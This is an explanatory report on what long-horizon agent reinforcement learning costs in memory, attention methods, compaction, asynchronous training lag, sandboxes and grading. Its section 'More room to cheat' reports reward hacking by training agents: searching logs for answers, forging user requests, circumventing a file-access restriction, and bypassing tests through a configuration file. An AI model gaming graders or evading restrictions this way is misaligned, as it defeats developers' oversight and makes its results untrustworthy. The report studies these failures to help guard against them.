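Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *TripleKV*, measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model with a much smaller cache, 96 KiB per token. Loading the model left about 32 GiB free on an H100 chip (a GiB is 7% more than a GB), enough for about six histories of 50,000 tokens. A history of a million tokens would need 92 GiB. When they ran 20 agents at once, the combined caches reached 127 GiB. The chip could serve only 4 to 9 agents at a time, however many were active.

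If a developer ran 512 attempts at once with the 60-layer model and every attempt reached a million tokens, the caches would need about 126 TB, the entire memory of roughly 890 H200 chips. In practice the system runs fewer attempts at a time or interrupts some of them. *Capture the lifecycle* reports that requests to two production coding agents and Codex accumulated 9,000 to 374,000 tokens, which would take 3 to 134 GB of cache per request with GLM-4.7.

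Once the rollouts finish, the trainer has to run each trajectory through the model again and work backwards to find how each weight should change. This takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass and requires the intermediate results from every layer. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that each layer stores about 20 vectors per token. At that rate, a million-token trajectory would produce about 20 terabytes of intermediate results in the 60-layer model. Storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest cuts this to about 1 terabyte but adds roughly one more forward pass. Trainers then split the sequence across many chips.

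### Waiting for tools

While an agent waits for a tool, its cache sits unused in memory. Jaiswal and colleagues found that these waits can last 100 seconds or more. A serving system that needs the space will usually remove the least recently used cache, which often belongs to an agent about to resume. In their tests, the system had already moved the cache to slower storage or discarded it for up to 76% of requests.

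Reading 5 GiB back from a solid-state drive took 1 to 2.5 seconds. Recomputing a discarded history can take even longer. Each turn typically added only 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, so recomputing a 50,000-token history means processing 20 to 50 old tokens for every new one. In tests reported in *ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), this recomputation made requests take up to seven times as long. *VenusRL* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the cache was almost full but few requests could reuse its contents.

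Keeping every cache in place wastes memory instead. *Continuum* (2025) keeps an agent's cache on the chip for a limited time, but other agents may have to wait for the space. When memory runs short, Kang and colleagues' system pauses some of the agents that are waiting for tools. It completed 1.8 to 3.9 times as much rollout work as earlier systems. Jaiswal and colleagues predict when each tool will finish, and they start moving the cache back from the drive before then. This cut the share of requests that had to wait for the drive from 45–76% to under 10%.

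Kang and colleagues measure a rollout's memory use as the amount of memory it occupies multiplied by the time it occupies it. If the cache grows steadily, a rollout ten times as long ends with ten times the cache and holds memory for ten times as long, so its memory use is a hundred times as high. Memory use can therefore grow quadratically with rollout length even when attention requires little computation.

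### Sparse, compressed and linear attention

Most tokens in a long history have little bearing on the next one, so a model can save computation by attending to only some of them. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods, used in alternating layers. One merges every 4 tokens into a single cache entry, scores all the entries with a lightweight component called an indexer, and attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens unmerged.

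At a million tokens, the larger V4 model does 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and uses a cache 10% the size. Its cache is about 2% of the size required by a common attention design with 8 sets of 128-number keys and values. The 60-layer example uses that design, so its 246 GB cache would shrink to about 5 GB.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing them with about 4 bits per number. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens, which is about as much as 3,600 tokens take up in the 60-layer example. Lengthening the history from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter. DeepSeek also keeps unused caches on drives for at least 72 hours, so an agent could wait days for an experiment without reprocessing its whole history.

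An indexer that scores every entry does more work per token as the history grows, so the total work is still quadratic, though with a much smaller constant. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping keys into nested clusters and searching only the promising ones. At 10 million tokens, it generated tokens 4.6 times as fast as an existing sparse method in a single attention layer, and 42.5 times as fast as full attention in another model. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches a tree of summaries, so the work per token grows only with the logarithm of the length. It generated tokens 3.8 times as fast as full attention at 524,000 tokens.

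Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state that the model updates after each token. Computation and memory per token then stay constant, but the model cannot retrieve exact details it has overwritten. Many designs therefore combine linear layers with some that attend to the whole history.

Attention methods that use less compute can also disrupt training. If the model generates rollouts with sparse attention but the trainer updates it with full attention, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. *Sparrow* (2026) reports that a simple version of this setup creates a mismatch large enough to destabilise training. DeepSeek avoids that particular mismatch because V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of pretraining.

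### Sharing a common beginning

All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so a system can process it once and share the cache. This saves a lot of computation when the prompt is long and the answers are short, but very little on long agent tasks. With 16 attempts of a million tokens each and a 5,000-token prompt, the system avoids processing 75,000 tokens out of 16 million, less than 0.5%.

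Reusing an agent's history from one turn to the next matters much more than sharing it between attempts. Jaiswal and colleagues cite measurements in which 85% to 99.5% of an agent's input tokens were already in the cache when the cache had enough room. Sharing between attempts would save more if the attempts branched off late in an episode.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so the agent can continue in a fresh context window. Each token then attends to at most a fixed number of earlier tokens, so the total computation grows only linearly with the length of the task.

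Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this costs. Suppose the agent compacts whenever its context reaches B tokens, and r tokens remain afterwards. It can add B − r new tokens before the next compaction, so a trajectory of T tokens has about T/(B − r) compactions. The model has to process the r remaining tokens again each time, which adds

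T × r/(B − r) tokens

If a model runs a million-token trajectory with a limit of 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 at each compaction, it processes about 111,000 extra tokens. The 60-layer model would still need only about a fifth of the computation it would need without compaction. If it kept 90,000 tokens each time, it would process 9 million extra.

On shorter tasks, the overhead of training with summaries can outweigh the savings. Penaloza and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on text adventure games with up to 32,000 tokens per episode, and compacted the history into a summary every ten turns. This used more chip time than training with the full history, mainly because the trainer had to process the retained text repeatedly.

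One solution is to delete the cache entries for the removed text and keep the rest unchanged. The trainer then hides the same text from the model. On the text games, this was 3.7 to 11.3 times as fast as ordinary compaction, with similar or better scores. The model can also use traces of the deleted text, because it computed the remaining entries while that text was still visible.

### Training the summary

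Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, show how much the quality of summaries affects an agent's success rate. They had one model do coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, although the agent's history was summarized only about once per task.

A poor summary might leave out a file path, an error message or a command that has already failed. The agent can often find a file path again in a few turns. The reason for abandoning an approach is harder to recover, and without it the agent may try the same approach again. These losses add up over a long task. If each summary kept a needed detail 95% of the time, the detail would survive eleven compactions only about 57% of the time.

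Reinforcement learning can train a model to write summaries of its context because the model writes them token by token, like any other action. In *CompactionRL*, the agent writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then continues from the summary and its last two turns. The final pass-or-fail reward applies to the summaries as well as to the agent's other actions. The algorithm reduces the credit for earlier parts of the trajectory according to how much the model wrote after them. Otherwise, it would treat each summary as if it came just before the final result.

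Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, in this way. All the scores below are percentages of tasks solved, and the SWE-bench figures come from a sample of 200 tasks:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning, compaction in use | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 |
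| Trained with compaction and on the summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| Trained and tested with a 160,000-token window, no compaction | 64.0 | 22.1 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from practice at working from summaries, while on Terminal-Bench nearly all of it came from training the agent to write the summaries, which became longer and more detailed. The agent with compaction could fill its 80,000-token window up to four times, for up to twice as many tokens in total as the agent with the long window, which makes the comparison between them less decisive. Z.ai, where three of the researchers were interns, uses the method to train its much larger GLM-5.2.

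A single final grade still says little about any one summary, because so many later actions also affect it. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal: a good summary should leave the agent acting as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, they let the agent continue from the summary, then compute how probable the same model would have found each possible next token if it could still see the original text. The summary's penalty is

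D = Σ KL(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history))

where the sum runs over the tokens the agent writes next. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. This needs no extra rollouts. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token window, it raised scores by 4.6 percentage points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with using the final reward alone.

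The comparison runs only until the next compaction, so it does not directly reward a summary for keeping details the agent will need much later. The final reward covers those details but is noisier.

### How fast costs grow in practice

Suppose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's extra computation rises in proportion to the length of the history. A million-token trajectory would then cost only about 12% more than it would if every token cost the same. The table compares this with the 60-layer example, with and without compaction:

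| Method | Increase in computation from 100,000 tokens to 1 million | Largest cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 55 times | 246 GB |
| Compaction from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 | 11 times | 25 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about 11 times | 0.9 GB |

With current methods, the computation for a trajectory grows roughly linearly up to about a million tokens. For a given model, it cannot grow much more slowly, because every token has to pass through the weights. Memory multiplied by time still grows quadratically unless compaction limits the cache, but from a base hundreds of times smaller.

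Falling prices could offset linear growth in cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. The longest publicly reported rollouts grew about tenfold a year between early 2025 and mid-2026, so if cost grew linearly with length, the cost of each would have stayed level or up to doubled annually. With full attention, going from 100,000 tokens to a million would have raised the cost several times more than falling prices reduced it.

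But Epoch AI's estimate isn't a price per token. In one of its examples, models scored about 27% on a set of hard maths problems using 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token of the newer model cost nearly three times as much. Developers training their largest models on new tasks cannot switch to a smaller model that has caught up with last year's best. They still benefit from cheaper chips, more efficient attention, and models that need fewer tokens for the same work.

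## Does clock time limit training on hours-long episodes?

A developer with enough chips can run thousands of episodes at once, but can't finish a ten-hour episode in a minute, because its steps must happen in order. The model produces each token from the ones before it, and the agent has to see the result of one action before choosing the next. Extra chips help the model generate each token faster, but only to a point.

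Updates also have to happen in order, because each one changes the policy that produces later attempts. Suppose training takes 200 updates, and each waits for a new batch of 10-hour episodes. Ignoring the time for the updates themselves, training takes

200 × 10 hours = 2,000 hours, or 83 days

however many chips the developer has.

The developer can avoid most of this delay by training on slightly out-of-date attempts. The policy lag is the number of updates the model has received since the version that produced an attempt. If a lag of eight is acceptable, the trainer can make eight updates in the time one episode takes, or one every 1.25 hours. The 200 updates then take 250 hours, about 10 days. The developer has to start a new batch every 1.25 hours, so eight batches of 512 attempts, or 4,096 episodes, are always running. The total computation is about the same, but the developer needs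 roughly eight times as many chips for an eighth of the time.

Alibaba seems to have used some overlap of this kind when it trained Qwen 3.8 on software repositories. Training averaged one update every 1.6 hours, although the slowest attempt at most tasks took at least four hours.

### Overlapping generation and training

Conventional systems alternate between generating a batch of attempts and training on it. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding chips to such a system soon stops helping. A chip generates text efficiently only when it works on many attempts at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, output rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts up to 128. Spreading a small batch over twice as many chips therefore makes each chip about half as productive. Short attempts also finish first, so the chips are left working on only a few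 long ones.

PipelineRL generates and trains at the same time on separate chips. After every update it sends the new weights to the generating chips, which pause briefly and then continue the same unfinished attempts. A trajectory can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy, with the oldest at the beginning. The maximum lag is

time to generate the longest attempt ÷ time between updates

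rounded up. On maths problems with 128 H100s, the system reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional one that made 32 updates per batch.

Other measured gains are similar in size. *Relax* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, another asynchronous system, and *LoongSage* (2026) one of up to 1.4 times over a system that alternates between generating and training on the same chips. These gains are much smaller than the eightfold gain in the example because they come mainly from using existing chips better. If chips are already busy half the time, removing the idle time can at most double their output.

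Changing the weights partway through an attempt also makes its key-value cache out of date. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it. If seven updates arrived at even intervals during a million-token episode, it would reprocess 3.5 million tokens in total. PipelineRL keeps the old cache. Piché and colleagues found that this made its output only slightly less like that of the current policy, but they tested sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so the effect on an agent's much longer history is uncertain.

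Developers already use asynchronous training for large coding agents. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters with generation clusters in the United States and Europe. After each update, Cursor sent only the changes in the weights, a few gigabytes of data. It also saved snapshots of the agents' environments so that a failure would not waste hours of work. Z.ai's system for *GLM-5* (2026) could run over 1,000 rollouts at once. But *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models still waits for full batches.

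### Handling the slowest attempts

When Moonshot trained Kimi K3, it paused unfinished attempts and resumed them later, a method it had already used for Kimi k1.5 and called partial rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the current policy writes only the newest segment of each attempt. Pausing attempts this way made training practical with contexts of 128,000 tokens, because no update had to wait for an entire long response.

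*APRIL* (2025) applies the same idea to whole batches. It starts more rollouts than the batch requires, stops when enough have finished, and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step. About 40% of the rollouts in each training step contained text from earlier versions of the policy.

Another option is to set slow tasks aside and run them again later in a batch of their own. *DARTS* (2026) describes a system that does this and so keeps all the training data up to date. Restarting is reasonable for a maths answer that takes minutes, but it wastes a lot of work if an agent has already been running for eight hours. *TAILROLL* (2026) instead stops the last attempts in a group once enough of the others have finished to make a comparison.

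These methods keep the chips busy but don't shorten the slow episodes, and they can change what the model learns from. If the trainer takes episodes in the order they finish, the first batches contain mostly short ones. If it stops slow episodes early, the model gets less practice at the longest tasks, which are the ones the developer wanted it to learn.

### How much lag is acceptable

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared limits on lag using an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and the team used eight from then on. Their asynchronous system also learned more efficiently than one that generated a large batch and then made several updates from it.

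Piché and colleagues found no loss of learning per attempt when they made 8 or 16 updates from one batch. With 32 updates, learning became slower and less stable, and with 64 it failed completely.

There is less evidence for agents. *Li²SAO* (2026) trains coding agents with a maximum lag of eight and refreshes the weights between an agent's steps. Chengxi Taylor, a co-founder of General Reasoning, said in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) that a lag of up to eight steps is normally acceptable "from our experience". That is one company's experience with its own setup, and she gave no measurements.

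Even a small lag can hurt training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing more lag slowed learning early in training, so processing more attempts per hour does not necessarily make the model improve faster. Some lag builds up while the model is writing an attempt, and some while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but with ten-hour episodes most of the lag would build up during the episode itself.

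*DORA* (2026) found that, on problems of similar difficulty, attempts one update behind succeeded as often as attempts with no lag. Across all problems, the lagged attempts succeeded less often (55.6% versus 58.9%) because harder problems produce longer answers, which are more likely to still be running when an update arrives. The comparison does not measure how useful lagged attempts are for training, and it covers a lag of only one update.

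### Correcting for an older policy

The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives each token a weight of

ρ = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that wrote it

If the older policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 30%, the token's weight is 1.5. Tokens that the current policy would choose more often count for more, and the others count for less.

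To correct a whole trajectory exactly, the trainer would have to multiply the weights of all its tokens, which compounds small differences. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The product would typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 over 10,000 tokens and about 22,000 over a million. At a million tokens, a few trajectories would therefore dominate the update.

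The effective sample size measures this loss:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If nine attempts have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 10, the ten together are worth only about 3.3 equally weighted attempts.

Most systems therefore weight each token separately and limit the weights. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps them between 0.2 and 5. *GLM-5* drops any token whose weight falls outside a set range. It also uses the probabilities recorded when the model wrote the text, so the trainer does not have to keep every old version of the model.

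Weighting tokens separately makes training more stable, but it only partly corrects for the older policy. The weight adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take an action in a given situation, but not for how likely it is to reach that situation. If the updated agent would choose a different design in the first hour, the next nine hours may teach it to handle problems it would no longer meet. Limiting the weights adds further bias, especially for actions whose probability has changed a lot. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that fixed limits become less reliable as lag grows and proposes tighter limits for the most out-of-date tokens.

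Many systems discard data that is too old. *GLM-5* drops a trajectory if the oldest policy version that contributed to it is too far behind the current one, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) drops rollouts that span too many versions. These rules also limit episode length. If the trainer updates the policy every 1.25 hours and accepts a lag of eight updates, it discards any episode that runs much longer than ten hours.

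*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a less wasteful rule that excludes only the tokens that are too old. But the oldest tokens come from the start of an episode, when an agent often makes its most important decisions, such as choosing a plan. With those tokens excluded, the agent could learn almost nothing about these decisions while still learning to carry out the plan.

### Smaller updates can cancel the gain

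A large lag does less harm if each update changes the model only slightly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and how many updates pass before the generating chips receive new weights. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems without correcting for lag.

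The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval between deliveries. In the main tests on the smaller models, it was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with an interval of 8 updates and 1 × 10⁻⁷ with an interval of 16. Runs always collapsed when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Some of these runs improved for hundreds of updates before collapsing, so early progress did not show that a setup was stable.

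If this rule held everywhere, accepting more lag might save no time, because a developer who made updates eight times as often might have to make each one an eighth of the size. But the limit matters only when the learning rate is already close to it, and corrections can probably raise the limit. Piché and colleagues corrected with importance weights and made 16 updates per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ without a visible loss. The product of those two numbers is five times the level at which all of Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. The two setups differ in other ways too, so the correction may not be the only reason.

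### When episodes last for weeks

Taylor said that when an episode takes weeks, the lag will inevitably exceed eight updates if training continues, so the training chips have to sit idle. The trainer could use a critic's estimate before the episode ends, but that estimate may be wrong. If the developer waits, 200 updates take:

| Episode length | Waiting for every batch | With a lag of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
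| 1 hour | 8 days | 1 day |
| 10 hours | 83 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | 200 days | 25 days |
| 1 week | 3.8 years | 175 days |
| 30 days | 16 years | 2.1 years |

Epoch AI estimates that training runs are not worthwhile beyond a median of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started too early.

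A simple calculation gives the same median. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date and starts L years earlier. A longer run has more time to compute, but uses older methods and chips. If their combined efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the useful computation is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance for the money. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and L is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress would make the longest worthwhile run shorter. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, it would be 5.7 months.

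With a limit of 8.6 months and a lag of eight, the longest practical episode depends on how many updates the model needs:

| Updates | Example | Longest episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | Alibaba's training of Qwen 3.8 on repositories | 44 days |
| 200 | The example above | 10.5 days |
| 7,400 | Khatri and colleagues' longest run, on maths | 6.8 hours |

These limits are somewhat generous, because Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole training run, including pretraining. But a developer who can switch to better chips and methods partway through loses less by starting early.

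More chips could help indirectly if larger batches reduced the number of updates needed, but Khatri and colleagues' results are not very encouraging. Using 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 raised the model's estimated ceiling from 61% to 64.5% of held-out problems. It also took about four times as much computation to get halfway to that ceiling, though each batch was less than three times as large. The larger batches therefore seem to have produced a better model without reducing the number of updates.

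### Slower experiments

Longer episodes also slow the development of the training method, because each experiment takes longer. Khatri and colleagues mostly limited the model's reasoning to about 12,000 tokens "for faster iteration". Testing one design choice still took up to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 80 chips. When they raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, the model needed 4.4 times as much computation to get halfway to its performance ceiling, although that ceiling was higher.

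With ten-hour episodes, a test of 200 updates would take ten days even with a lag of eight. A team could run about 36 such tests in a row in a year, compared with about 180 if each took two days. It could run many at the same time, but then it couldn't use the results of one to design the next.

Some faults also take many updates to appear. Cursor found that faster but less exact arithmetic made training fail after roughly a hundred updates. At one update every 1.25 hours, the failure would take about five days to appear. The slowest collapse Song and colleagues observed came after 320 updates, which would take nearly 17 days at the same rate.

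Researchers can test ideas on short tasks first. Khatri and colleagues could often predict the results of a long run from its early stages, but some methods that looked best on a small budget fell behind on a larger one. Short tasks also produce very little lag, so they are a poor test of how a method handles it.

### Shortening the episodes

Developers can make the model generate text faster. For *GLM-5*, Z.ai generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers and had the model predict several tokens at a time. Predicting several tokens helps the slowest attempts most, because a chip with only a few attempts left has spare capacity. Z.ai also processed long histories on separate chips so that this work did not interrupt agents that were writing.

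An agent can also learn to finish sooner. Cursor lowered Composer 2's reward when it used more tokens, tool calls and turns, and the agent learned to make several tool calls at once. Parallel subagents could shorten some tasks further. These methods don't help much when an agent spends most of its time waiting for slow tests or real-world events.

If agents work 6 to 50 times as fast as people, as in the *MirrorCode* example, they can do a month of human work (160 hours) in 3 to 27 hours. A 10.5-day episode would cover about nine months to six years of full-time human work. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from one working week, they would reach that range in roughly 19 to 30 months. Clock time would become a serious limit sooner if agents' speed advantage were smaller on longer tasks, or if training needed many more than 200 updates.

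## What environments and grading cost

The model is only part of the cost of a long episode. The agent needs a computer to work on until the episode ends, processor time for builds and tests, and sometimes paid services. The training system also has to save the agent's work in case something fails, and grade the result. On short coding tasks, all of this adds a few per cent to the cost of running and training the model.

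### The agent's computer

Each attempt gets its own sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system, so it isolates the agent better than a container does but uses more memory.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for 122 training runs at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. A typical sandbox had 2 processors and 8 GiB of memory. The list price of a machine with 96 processors was $4.75 an hour, so a sandbox cost about 10 cents an hour based on its share of the processors, or 20 cents based on its share of the memory. The list price of a machine with eight B200 GPUs was about $161 an hour. The runs used 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour. With an allowance for repeated tests and evaluation, sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs.

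Those attempts were short, with a budget of 16,384 tokens, but length alone need not change the percentage, because an agent that works ten times as long uses ten times as much sandbox time and about ten times as much of the model's time. At Amazon's prices, the sandbox for a ten-hour attempt would cost $1 to $2.

Most sandboxes do little computing. Amazon's were idle 74–91% of the time, waiting for the model to write its next action. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, so DeepSeek can run 3,200 containers on one machine. Memory is harder to share, because the agent's files and running programs have to stay in place between commands. The median container lasted 17 minutes, and the longest-running 1% lasted more than three hours.

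Starting sandboxes and passing commands to them also takes time. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) found that this took 23 to 43 seconds in an attempt with 150 actions, depending on the type of sandbox. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, but even their highest figure is 0.6% of the 1.93 hours that an average attempt took in Alibaba's training of Qwen 3.6.

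Paid services could easily cost more than the sandbox. If a search service charged one cent per query, an attempt with 300 queries would cost $3. Live websites may block agents, so developers often buy replicas. SemiAnalysis reports that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for an Epoch AI newsletter, and one person in the industry told them that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. A developer can use the same replica for hundreds of tasks.

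### Failures and snapshots

Sandbox failures can also ruin training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that spent considerable effort adjusting its algorithm because training kept crashing or improving slowly. An audit then found sandbox failures in about 16% of early attempts. Full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6–7% of attempts. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with blank observations for about 40 steps. Repairs cut the sandbox error rate to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

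A sandbox that fails to start wastes little, because the agent has not done any work yet. A failure late in a long episode can waste all of it. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, and the agent has to start again from the beginning each time:

| Episode length | Chance of at least one failure | Average time to finish, starting over | Average time with hourly snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
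| 1 hour | 1% | 1.01 hours | 1.01 hours |
| 10 hours | 10% | 10.5 hours | 10.05 hours |
| 100 hours | 63% | 172 hours | 100.5 hours |

The last column leaves out the time to save and restore a snapshot, which is usually short. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that saving a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds and restoring it takes at most a second. But these snapshots contain only files, so the agent loses any running server or debugger.

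DeepSeek's virtual machines avoid this by saving their memory as well. When another job needs the GPUs, the system saves each machine and shuts it down, then restores it when the agent next sends a command. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a system that also stops the task's clock, so the agent does not run out of time while it is suspended. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox, such as sending an email.

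If an attempt cannot be rescued, the trainer should at least not count it as the model's failure. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives such attempts zero weight in the update. The developer still pays for them, and the training data shifts towards shorter episodes because longer ones are more likely to break.

### Grading longer work

Unit tests often take seconds, but they can still slow training. In Amazon's measurements, running one set of tests took 8–11% of the time per update, and running two sets took 38%.

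Tests alone are not enough to grade many long tasks. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to diagnose a failed software deployment, repair the code and deploy it again. A record of the agent's commands shows that it requested a new deployment, but not that the software now works. The grader, a model with tools, has to inspect the live system, so the environment must stay open after the agent has finished. Garg, whose company Theta Software builds environments, recommends giving the grader read-only access so that it can't change what it is grading.

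The record of a long attempt may not fit in the grader's context window. Garg suggests storing it in a database that the grader can search. If the grader reads the whole record and is as large as the agent's model, it has to process each token just as that model did, but it can do this faster than the agent wrote the text because a chip can process many existing tokens at once. Using three graders to reduce inconsistency would triple the cost of grading.

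For a research project, the grader might have to repeat the experiments. Rerunning one that took eight hours on a single B200 would cost about $160 at Amazon's list price. Grading by experts is even harder to scale. If an expert spent two hours grading each of 512 attempts, a single update would need 1,024 hours, about half a working year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $102,400, compared with about $129,000 to run the attempts at the *MirrorCode* price of $251 each. Experts can instead write a detailed marking scheme once and let a model apply it, but Garg warns that models apply overloaded schemes inconsistently.

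### What a wrong grade costs

Even unit tests sometimes give wrong grades. Yan and colleagues ran the tests on 500 correct solutions and found that 15 passed or failed depending on conditions such as network access. On two other tasks, the tests passed when the agent had changed nothing. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* states that incorrect system settings reversed the grade on 6–7% of samples during training until the team fixed the settings.

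Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the grader reverses each grade with probability e. Good attempts then receive an average grade of 1 − e and bad ones receive e, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. The noise stays about the same, so the trainer needs

1/(1 − 2e)²

times as many attempts to learn as much. With e at 6.5%, that is 32% more. For an update with 512 attempts, the extra attempts would cost about $160 at $1 each and about $41,000 at $251 each.

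Wrong grades do much more damage when success is rare. If 1% of attempts succeed and the grader misgrades 6.5% of both successes and failures, 7.4% of attempts will pass, but only about one in eight of those will be real successes. Even with an error rate of 1%, half of the passes will be false. If the only pass in a group of eight attempts is false, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.6 and reinforces every token in it. Real graders may fail good work more often than they pass bad work. That would cause fewer false passes but waste some of the few successes the developer has paid for.

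### More room to cheat

Random grading errors average out over enough attempts, but errors the agent can cause do not. If the agent finds a way to get a passing grade without doing the task, training will reinforce that behaviour. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality in an environment.

A longer episode gives the agent more chances to find a weakness. If the chance were 0.1% per turn, the agent would find one in about 6% of 60-turn attempts and 63% of 1,000-turn attempts. Longer tasks also have more requirements that a grader could fail to check.

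DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for leftover answers and online package collections for existing implementations of the required code. They also tried to forge requests from the user. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction by swapping the contents of two files at a low level, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. An agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests entirely.

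Developers can block many of these routes. Du and colleagues restrict network access through a separate program that the agent can't modify, and they hide the project's later history, which may contain the solution. But Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. Inspecting the whole attempt helps, but costs more as attempts get longer.

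### How much to spend on each task

Developers also have to create the tasks. How much is worth spending on each task depends on how much computation they will use to train on it, and published estimates of that amount differ widely.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader expected about 100 updates with around 100 attempts each, or about 10,000 attempts in total. At the same price per attempt, that would cost $1,000 to $10,000.

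The estimate and the reply may refer to different things. A training run usually draws new tasks for each update. With 16 attempts per task and no repeats, 10,000 attempts would cover 625 tasks. The reply therefore makes more sense for a whole environment, such as a replica website with hundreds of tasks, than for one task.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate a higher price per attempt in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 per attempt at xAI's price of $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4. A training run that makes 64 attempts at a task would then spend $480 on it, and five such runs would spend $2,400. They argue that spending only $100 on the task itself would be a false economy, because a poor task wastes the computation. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and they predicted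 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one.

Much of the disagreement over price comes from differences in the length of attempts. K2-Horizon's agents averaged 18,000 to 62,000 tokens per attempt, which would cost $0.27 to $0.93 at $15 per million tokens, within Redwood's range. Qwen 3.8's attempts used up to 700,000 tokens, which would cost $10.50 at the same price. These estimates are probably too high, since the price includes a profit margin and many of the tokens came from tools.

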